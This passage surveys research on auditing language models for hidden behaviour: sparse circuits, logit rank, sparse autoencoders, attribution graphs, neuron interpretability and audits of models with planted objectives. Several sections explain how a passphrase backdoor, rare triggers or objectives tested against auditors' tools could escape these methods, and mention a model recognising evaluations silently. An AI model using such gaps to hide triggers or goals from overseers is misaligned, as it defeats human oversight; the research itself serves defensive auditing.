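Developers could instead impose simplicity during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models while forcing most of their weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then looked for circuits, which are small parts of the network that can still do a particular task after the researchers remove everything else. The tasks were simple, such as closing a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

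On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the network was using it. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections. A small circuit therefore only approximately describes what the model does on the task.

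Among networks of the same size, those with sparser weights were less capable. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 is larger than that. The team also trained sparse models together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. This could help people study a dense model without replacing it, although what they learn depends on how accurate the translation is.

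A sparse network can still contain a trigger. A single ReLU neuron with 20 incoming weights and a threshold can respond to exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. The search for circuits would probably miss this neuron because it keeps only the parts of the network needed for tasks the researchers have chosen. Someone checking the weights one at a time would be more likely to notice it.

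*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a step towards that kind of inspection by testing whether single weights have understandable roles. It examined Gao and colleagues' sparse model for computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed its tests, far more than in the dense ones, so an auditor of a dense model would first need another way to divide it into understandable parts.

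## Measurements of structure in language models' outputs

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token inputs. Researchers cannot list its output for every input, as they can for a network with 7-bit inputs, so they have to infer its structure from samples.

### The table of scores

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied logit rank in five trained models: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b. The numbers give the approximate count of weights in billions. They built a table for each model:

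1. Take 200-character passages from a collection of texts and cut each one at a random point, at least 50 characters in.
2. Keep the first part of some passages as beginnings and the last part of others as continuations, about 10,000 of each.
3. Join every beginning to every continuation and record the model's scores for the next token. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, shifted to average zero over the vocabulary.
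4. For each continuation, keep only the scores of the 50 tokens most likely to follow it when it stands alone.

The table has one row per beginning and about five billion entries. With the full vocabulary, it would have about ten trillion. Because beginnings and continuations come from different passages, most of the joined texts change subject in the middle. The main tables used Wikipedia, and the team also tested OLMo-1b with smaller tables of scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages.

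Similar rows tend to belong to related texts. For example, the row most similar to that of a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria came from a passage about a former air base in Canada.

A table without continuations would automatically have low rank, because a language model's last step multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix. The rank can't exceed the length of that list, which is usually a few thousand. Golowich and colleagues point out that this puts no useful limit on the rank once the table includes continuations, because the rank could then grow exponentially with the length of the text.

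Some of the structure may come from language itself. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) looked at how often different tokens follow given phrases in a body of text. It reports that a table of rank 2,560 fits these frequencies much better than the largest models it tested do. It leaves open whether this would hold with more samples.

### An exponent just above one half

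Any table is a sum of rank-1 tables, whose sizes are its singular values. Adding the r largest of these tables gives the best rank-r approximation by squared error, and that error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

For OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. Most of the other trained models and datasets also had exponents slightly above ½. For OLMo-1b before training, the exponent was 0.374.

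An exponent of one half is a threshold because the square of the i-th singular value then falls as 1/i, and the sum of these squares grows without limit. With any larger exponent the sum is finite, so some fixed rank leaves out less than 10% of it, however large the table becomes. With a smaller exponent, the rank needed grows in proportion to the table. At 0.374, a rank of about two thirds of the number of rows is needed to leave out only 10%.

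But a fixed rank can still be enormous. If the power law continued forever with an exponent of 0.536, the share left out at rank r would be about 0.96/r^0.072. The same arithmetic for other exponents gives:

| Exponent | Rank that leaves out half of the squared total | Rank that leaves out 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 19 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.536 | 8,600 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 0.6 | 18 | 57,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

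These are extrapolations, since nobody has measured a table that large. In a table with 10,000 rows, the same law gives a rank of about 2,600 for 10%. A description of rank 4 × 10¹³ would be far bigger than OLMo-7b, which has about seven billion weights.

The paper's theorem uses a stricter measure of error, the square root of the fraction of the summed squared singular values that is left out. Leaving out 10% of that sum is a 32% error on this scale, and reducing the error to 10% would take a rank of about 3 × 10²⁷. However, the fitted power law excludes the largest singular value. If that value alone held half of the sum, a rank of about three billion would be enough to leave out only 10% of the sum.

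The results are also very sensitive to the exponent, and a drop of 0.04 would put OLMo-7b below the threshold. Golowich and colleagues found the exponent essentially unchanged in smaller parts of each table. In an appendix, however, they say it tends to fall slightly as tables grow, and they use this to explain why two smaller tables had slightly lower exponents. If the exponent fell with size, smaller tables should have higher exponents, so the direction of the drift is unclear.

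The paper reports no trend with model size, and its selection of models could hardly establish one. Only OLMo is included in two sizes, and the larger has just seven billion weights.

### Predictions can be simpler than scores

Squared error counts a mistake in a token's score equally, however unlikely the token is. Golowich and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the approximation's. KL divergence is zero when the two agree and gives more weight to tokens that the model is likely to choose.

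For OLMo-7b, the average divergence fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500. The divergence followed a similar power law in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, which suggests that the pattern would continue in larger tables. The untrained model did not show this consistency across table sizes.

These results are compatible with the huge ranks in the arithmetic. A small squared error guarantees a small divergence, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small squared error, so an approximation can predict the likely tokens well while missing much of the squared total. The divergence is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know how a model usually continues ordinary text. Neither measure helps much in finding rare outputs, because a word that the model produces only after one particular beginning may not be among the 50 tokens kept for each continuation. Tests with 200 tokens,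 or with 50 random ones, gave similar results but still covered a tiny part of the vocabulary.

Low rank appears early in training. In OLMo-1b, the divergence from a low-rank approximation dropped sharply at first and then rose slowly for the rest of training, so the model became somewhat less simple by this measure after that drop.

Much of the structure in the relations between rows also remained when the team shuffled the tokens of the continuations, and different trained models shared much of it. Golowich and colleagues warn that this structure could weaken filters that screen prompts.

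### Learning a copy from queries

A model with an exact logit rank of d is equivalent to a machine whose state is d numbers. When the machine reads a token, it multiplies its state by a fixed matrix for that token, then computes the scores for the next token as a linear function of the result. Such a machine is simple to describe but can be large. With d = 500 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrices contain at least 25 billion numbers.

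Random samples are not enough to learn every such machine efficiently. Even a rank of 2 allows a model to produce parities with occasional errors, and most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn these from samples. However, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, prove that a learner can succeed if it can also ask questions. It must be able to submit any text and receive the scores of all possible next tokens, with at most small errors. It also needs complete texts sampled from the model. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

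1. Sample texts from the model and choose a set of beginnings whose rows can be combined to reproduce the others on a small set of continuations.
2. Sample new texts and predict the scores at each point by combining the chosen rows.
3. Check the predictions against the model's scores on further continuations. If one fails, add that continuation to the set and start again.
4. Stop when every prediction passes.

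Each failure reveals a direction in the table that the earlier continuations missed. A table of rank d has only d independent directions, so the number of restarts at each position in the text is roughly proportional to d. The total work is polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy.

The model's logit rank only has to be approximately low, but the permitted error is very small. At rank d, the average error in the scores must be below 1/d^C for some large constant C, with further limits that depend on the vocabulary and text length. In OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell only as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold requires a rank ten billion times higher.

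Choosing a higher rank therefore doesn't help. Even if C were only 1, going from rank 10 to rank 1,000 would reduce the permitted error by 99% but the actual error by only 37%. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap between these exponents but still consider low logit rank a reasonable approximation of modern models. The theorem does not yet provide a guarantee for any model they measured.

They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a model with eight million weights that generates children's stories. The resulting rank-4,000 copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

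If the method worked on a large model, an auditor could keep a copy after the owner withdrew access. The auditor could run further tests on the copy without revealing them to the owner, or compare it with the model in use to check whether the owner had replaced the original. The theorem guarantees that the copy is close in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. If the distance is 1%, the copy's rate of insulting stories is within one percentage point of the original's. But the copy might never produce something that the original writes once in a thousand texts.

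### Interactions between parts of a prompt

Other researchers study one prompt at a time. They divide it into n parts, such as words or sentences, hide different combinations of them and record how one of the model's outputs changes. This gives a function on n-bit strings, with one bit for each part, and its Fourier coefficients measure how groups of parts act together. For example, in the review "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each look negative, but together they make the sentence positive.

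Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the large coefficients without trying every group. Their method adds many coefficients together in different combinations, then uses an error-correcting code to work out which ones were large. They tested it on a small model that classifies film reviews, measuring how much of the variation in its output the recovered interactions explained when random words were hidden:

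| Words in the review | Interactions found | Variation explained | Explained by single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 100% | 84% |
| 64–127 | 118 | 87% | 66% |
| 256–511 | 100 | 76% | 62% |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 71% | 59% |

Fewer than 100 interactions explain most of the variation in the model's output for a review of over 1,000 words, even though the number of possible interactions has more than 300 digits. But the remaining 29% matters to an auditor whose guarantee requires nearly all of the Fourier weight to be in large coefficients. The fall in the number of interactions doesn't show that longer reviews are simpler, because the number of model runs rose only from about 16,000 to 43,000, and the search may have missed more interactions in the longer reviews.

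Results were weaker for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights, when it answered questions about longer texts. Depending on length, the interactions explained 48–67% of the variation on one set of questions and 57–87% on another. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

Such an analysis can still help explain a specific mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a question about a trolley moving away from five people. The analysis found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people.

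Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs about tenfold by assuming that large interactions contain smaller ones. If three words interact strongly, at least some pairs of them usually do too. In 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, removing one part from a strong interaction left another of the strongest interactions more than 80% of the time. They then fitted decision trees to the model's outputs and read the interactions off the trees. About 200 interactions were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Sparsity alone was not enough for the faster method, because in simulations the trees did badly on functions made of a few five-way interactions with no smaller ones inside them.

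Related work uses AND interactions, which take effect only when every part of a group is present, and OR interactions, which need just one part. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found a few strong interactions and many near zero in models ranging from BERT-large, released in 2018, to Qwen2.5-14B. It used 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in the models it tested. These results don't establish how sparsity changes with model size, because the models also differ in design and training.

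In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3–5% of interactions closely reproduced a model's output on all masked versions of a prompt. That is a small number only when the prompt has few parts. Each possible group of parts counts as one interaction, so 3% is about 31 interactions for a ten-part prompt but about 4 × 10²⁸ for a 100-part prompt. The theory behind these studies also assumes conditions that rule out outputs dominated by dense interactions among very many parts.

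### Compression and generalisation

Compression offers a way to measure the simplicity of a whole model. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of a model that someone chose before seeing the test data. A trained model depends on its training data, so a bound based on those data has to hold for every model that training might have produced. If descriptions of K bits each get a 2⁻ᴷ share of the permitted failure probability δ, then with probability at least 1−δ,

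error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent examples. A model that compresses to a billion bits, trained on a trillion examples, would have an error at most 1.9 percentage points higher on new data. With only a billion examples, the gap could be 59 points.

This is why it matters what counts as an example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first better-than-guessing bounds for language models. It covered models with up to about 800 million weights, and the larger ones had better bounds. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as examples, which greatly increased n. It obtained useful bounds for LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Tokens in a document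 depend on one another, so such bounds need a more general inequality than Hoeffding's.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) examines models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common recipe for making the best use of computing power. At 16 bits per weight, the description of a model of any size is then 0.8 bits per training token, so the simple bound always gives a gap of about 53 percentage points. The paper finds that larger models store less information per weight and that their loss varies less from token to token. Together, these trends make the guaranteed gap between training and new data shrink as models grow.

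This is the clearest evidence that a form of simplicity improves with scale, but it concerns information relative to the amount of data. A model with ten times as many weights still has a longer description unless the information per weight falls tenfold. Christiano and colleagues' trigger detector depends on the total information, which limits the VC dimension. For a billion-bit model, a 99% guarantee would require the attacker to change fewer than one input in 1.5 trillion. At a billion queries a day, that is about one query in four years, compared with one in 6,500 years for an uncompressed model with 100 billion weights. But the detector would still take exponential time, and if compression changed the model's outputs, the guarantee would cover only the compressed version.

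### A passphrase

Suppose someone alters a model so that it ignores its safety training whenever a prompt contains a certain ten-word passphrase. A table built from 20,000 random passages would almost certainly not include the phrase. If one of the beginnings contained it, only that row would change, raising the rank by at most one. A model with an exactly low logit rank can therefore still have a trigger.

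The learning algorithm would probably miss the passphrase as well. Its queries are made of pieces of the model's own typical texts, plus a few arbitrary tokens. Golowich and colleagues require the scores to be close to a low-rank table only on average over such texts, and note that the scores on very unlikely texts could be far from it.

The interaction methods could miss a ten-word passphrase even if the auditor happened to analyse a prompt that contained it. If each word has an even chance of being hidden, all ten remain in only one of every 1,024 masked versions on average. An approximation could explain nearly all the variation across those versions and still be wrong about the original prompt. The auditor could discover this by comparing the approximation with the model on the full prompt, but would already need to have the passphrase.

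Compression bounds are no better at revealing it. Specifying ten words takes about 200 bits, and adding 200 bits to the billion-bit model trained on a trillion examples would widen the guaranteed gap of 1.9 percentage points by only about one ten-millionth of its size.

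## Measurements of structure inside language models

A language model computes its scores in many steps, and anyone who has the weights can record the intermediate results. As the model processes a token, each layer adds its results to a list of a few thousand numbers called the residual stream. The values in that list at a given layer are called an activation. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each neuron in the MLP adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires.

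Audits based on this record usually assume two kinds of simplicity. The first is that each activation is close to a sum of a few directions from a large set, where each direction stands for something a person could name. The second is that any one behaviour involves only a few of the model's components.

The Transformer Circuits Thread article on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet builds on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, a plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts at angles of 120 degrees. If one concept is active with strength 1, projecting the activation onto its direction gives 1 and projecting it onto each of the other two gives −½, so ignoring negative values recovers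 the right answer. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active together.

### Linear probes

A linear probe uses one direction in a model's activations to separate two kinds of text, such as honest and deceptive answers. The auditor collects activations x from labelled texts and fits weights w and a threshold b so that w·x is above b for one kind and below it for the other. The error term is the share of fresh labelled examples that the probe gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share reliably estimates the error rate on further texts from the same source, however complicated the model is. The auditor needs the simplicity assumption to conclude that the probe has found deception itself and to rely on it for other kinds of text.

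A probe's good fit to its training examples is weak evidence that it has found real structure in the model. Linear classifiers on d numbers have a VC dimension of d + 1, so a probe on activations of 5,376 numbers can fit 5,000 random labels perfectly. Testing the probe on new examples reveals this overfitting, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites many reports of probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, which would include the possibility that the network has learned nothing.

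### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the auditor has examples of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds its own list of directions. It is a separate network that researchers train on a large collection of activations:

1. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and sets all but a few of them to zero.
2. Each remaining latent multiplies its own fixed direction. The sum of the results is the reconstruction x̂.
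3. Training adjusts both steps to reduce the squared length of x − x̂. Some versions also add a penalty for each active latent, while others keep only the k largest.

A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent is most active and labels the latent. The error term is x − x̂, the part of the activation that the latents do not reconstruct.

One way to judge how much an SAE's reconstruction error matters is to replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ and run the rest of the model. Researchers have often reported how much performance this recovers compared with deleting the activation, a comparison that makes SAEs look good. Suppose a model's loss (its average prediction error) is 2 and deletion raises it to 12. An SAE that brings the loss to 2.5 recovers 95% of the lost performance, but 2.5 might be the loss of a far weaker model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius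 Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao, who had led work on scaling SAEs, basically agreed. Neel Nanda thought the claim seemed true but warned that converting loss into compute is difficult. Tracing a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

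A dictionary with more latents reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 SAEs on three models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights, using about 247,000 activations. They divided each error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a "nonlinear" remainder. The predictable part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE.

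With the number of active latents fixed, the predictable part shrank in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size. Letting more latents be active reduced the nonlinear part but made the description less sparse. In other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

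The predictable part may consist largely of features that a bigger dictionary would eventually learn. The nonlinear part seems harder to reduce. An improved encoder cut the total unexplained variation by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. When the team trained a new SAE on each part, the SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the predictable part unexplained, and the latents for the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, but the nonlinear part does affect the model's predictions, since it raised the loss about in proportion to its size. If the trend in the middle layers continues, activations there are only approximately sparse sums, and a bigger dictionary alone will not explain the rest.

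### Attribution graphs

An SAE shows what is present in an activation but not how the model uses it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs, and each of its features can contribute to all later layers. Training minimizes the squared prediction error summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features.

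The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in so that the output matches the model's exactly, then graph how the active features influence one another. Each error appears as a node with no incoming connections. If a feature receives 6 units of input from other features and 4 from error nodes, the graph accounts for 60% of its input and doesn't show where the rest came from. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

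In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", given its first letter. The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", to the output "DAG". The word "National" had almost no visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through attention, which the method leaves out.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The team's pruning removes about 90% of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the behaviour the graph explains, but a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it took a few hours of human work to understand the circuits for prompts of only tens of words. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers said the graphs gave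 them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They could check these successful cases by changing a feature inside the real model and seeing whether other features responded as expected from the graph. The other features mostly responded as expected, with some deviations.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Pruning is a heuristic for finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that researchers use approximations because an exact search is intractable.

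Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts activates several neurons, and that any one of those neurons is enough to produce the output for that prompt. The smallest circuit that works on all the prompts is then the smallest set of neurons that includes at least one activated by each prompt. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even for plain MLPs, and that several kinds of approximation don't help. An earlier talk by Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reported a similar result. Knowing that a small circuit exists doesn't generally make it tractable to find. Five neurons out of 10,000 can be chosen in about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways, and for many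 versions of the problem, no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth. So even when the second simplicity assumption is true of a model, it may not help much in finding the circuit.

These are worst-case results about the best possible answer. An auditor who only needs a working circuit can remove neurons one at a time and put back any that change the behaviour on a fixed list of prompts when removed. With 10,000 neurons, one pass takes 10,000 tests per prompt. The remaining circuit works on those prompts, but it may be much larger than necessary, and removing neurons in a different order may leave a different circuit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the existence of several circuits for one behaviour perhaps the greatest challenge in the field. It adds that removing random components sometimes has a similar effect to removing the supposed circuit.

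Computational hardness becomes a problem when the auditor needs a claim about all possible circuits. It may be easy to find one route by which a model refuses dangerous requests, but showing that no other combination of components can override the refusal on any input means searching the whole space of combinations and inputs.

### The 2026 argument about neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and traced circuits through neurons directly. This removes the reconstruction error, because the neurons are the model's own parts. Only the neurons that the auditor drops or cannot label remain unexplained.

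Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

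*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a related mixture-of-experts model, in which the experts are groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. When the team replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the best possible substitute could have repaired. The team acknowledges that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

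Work at Anthropic supports part of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the word "John" in both cases, so the mixture is less arbitrary than it looks. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons were related to the fact, so the model's representation of it was spread out but still readable.

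A reply from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity holds up as models grow. It covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number went up:

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
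|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As with compression, the relative measure improves with size while the absolute one gets worse. The reply also found that Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the same model needs 12% of its active neurons, even when one ranks them all together and keeps the strongest. This is still sparse. The 90% figure for single jobs is a separate claim that inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

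Some of the disagreement may be about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack concepts together in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, Engels and colleagues could be right about the dark matter in the residual stream and Cammarata about the neurons.

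Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims mainly to explain models fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

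Lindsey and Cammarata don't directly contradict each other, because a model can have readable parts and still be far too big for a person to read in full. At 286,000 neurons per token, someone reading one label per second would need more than three days for a single token, and would still have to work out how the neurons interact. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the experiments at scale, which might work, but nobody has yet used this approach to produce a complete account of a large model.

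Tools that turn activations into text make a different simplicity assumption, that a passage of text can hold what matters in an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The objective is again to reduce the reconstruction error, so the method works to the extent that the assumption holds. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, although they became more informative as it went on. Anthropic bases monitors in production on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

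### The other five per cent

An audit that explains 95% of a model's activity on ordinary text may leave more than 5% of the possible problems undetected, because the 95% is an average and a hidden behaviour can be very rare. If some feature is active on one token in a million and an SAE misses the whole activation each time, the unexplained share rises by about 0.0001 percentage points.

The training objective makes an SAE likely to miss rare features. A latent reduces the average error in proportion to how often its feature occurs, so when the number of latents is limited, training favors common features. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work showing that how often a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. A rare trigger is therefore more likely than a common behavior to be in the twentieth of the model that the SAE leaves unexplained.

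The auditor also cannot infer the part of an activation that the SAE misses from the part it captures. Suppose an activation has 4,000 numbers and 60 active latents, in an SAE that ignores latents below a threshold. A small enough change in any of at least 3,940 independent directions leaves those 60 latents exactly the same and activates no others. The change goes entirely into the error term, where later layers can still use and amplify it. Two models could differ only in this way, one harmless and one not, and the auditor would see identical latents, identical labels and an almost identical score.

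The neuron results have the same gap. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 per token. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or it could mean that the right word becomes about 330 times less likely on one token in 100 and the rest are unaffected. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related objection to Goodfire's results. The researchers' choice of prompts matters a great deal, because one of the original reasons to study a model's insides was to anticipate problems that nobody had seen yet.

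An auditor can at least monitor the size of the error. In Engels and colleagues' experiments, a linear function of the activation predicted 70–95% of the variation in that size, so a monitor could flag inputs with unexpectedly large errors. The monitor would have to be running when the trigger arrived, and it would miss a small change. Compact proofs are stricter because they assume the worst about the remainder, which is also why their bounds become so loose.

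### Audits of models with planted objectives

A partial tool can still catch problems, because finding a hidden objective doesn't require explaining the rest of the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, including things that the training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and well-chosen prompts. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The extra access evidently mattered, but since the successful teams also had the training data, the result doesn't show what SAEs can do without it.

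Later tools depend less on that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read activations as text did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the training data. The same tool was also useful in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model with no planted objective. It revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this, and the team corroborated these cases with independent methods.

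Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, that researchers had trained into models. They also studied models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. A tax authority would find the comparison harder to make, because a supplier it distrusts does not have to hand over the original model. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at simply detecting harmful text.

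Planted objectives also allow a kind of guarantee that does not require explaining the whole model. Suppose an audit catches 70% of planted objectives and never raises a false alarm, and one model in ten has a real hidden objective. A model that passes then has about a 3% chance of hiding one. This calculation assumes that the audit would catch real objectives as often as planted ones, but it assumes nothing about sparse sums or small circuits. Researchers usually plant an objective by giving a model some extra training, and they do not usually also train the model to defeat the auditor's tools. An objective that arose over a whole training run, or that a supplier had tested against the same SAEs, might escape the audit far more often than 30% of the time.

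## Tests of frontier systems

The companies with the strongest models keep the weights private, so outside researchers mostly learn about these models by testing them. Some tests bear on the bounded-depth argument's conclusion that hard reasoning has to appear in a model's text. Others bear on an assumption behind every audit by sampling, that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

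### Reasoning without written steps

One way to test the first assumption is to stop a model from writing anything before its answer and see how hard a problem it can still solve. Gould and colleagues did this in a June 2026 paper, *Think Fast*. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, ran 37 of the same benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The method converts the results into human time:

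1. Each problem comes with an estimate of how long a person would need to solve it.
2. A prompt tells the model to begin its reply with the final answer. In 31 of the benchmarks, the whole answer is a single token.
3. The researchers correct the scores for lucky guesses and give every benchmark equal weight.
4. They fit a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The model's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

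The horizon for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3.0 minutes. The same calculation gave Astra 2.5 hours on the short-answer benchmarks, but the follow-up describes that figure as unreliable. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection has few long problems, so the fitted curve is almost flat. On that curve, Astra would have a 27% chance of solving a problem that takes a person 96 hours.

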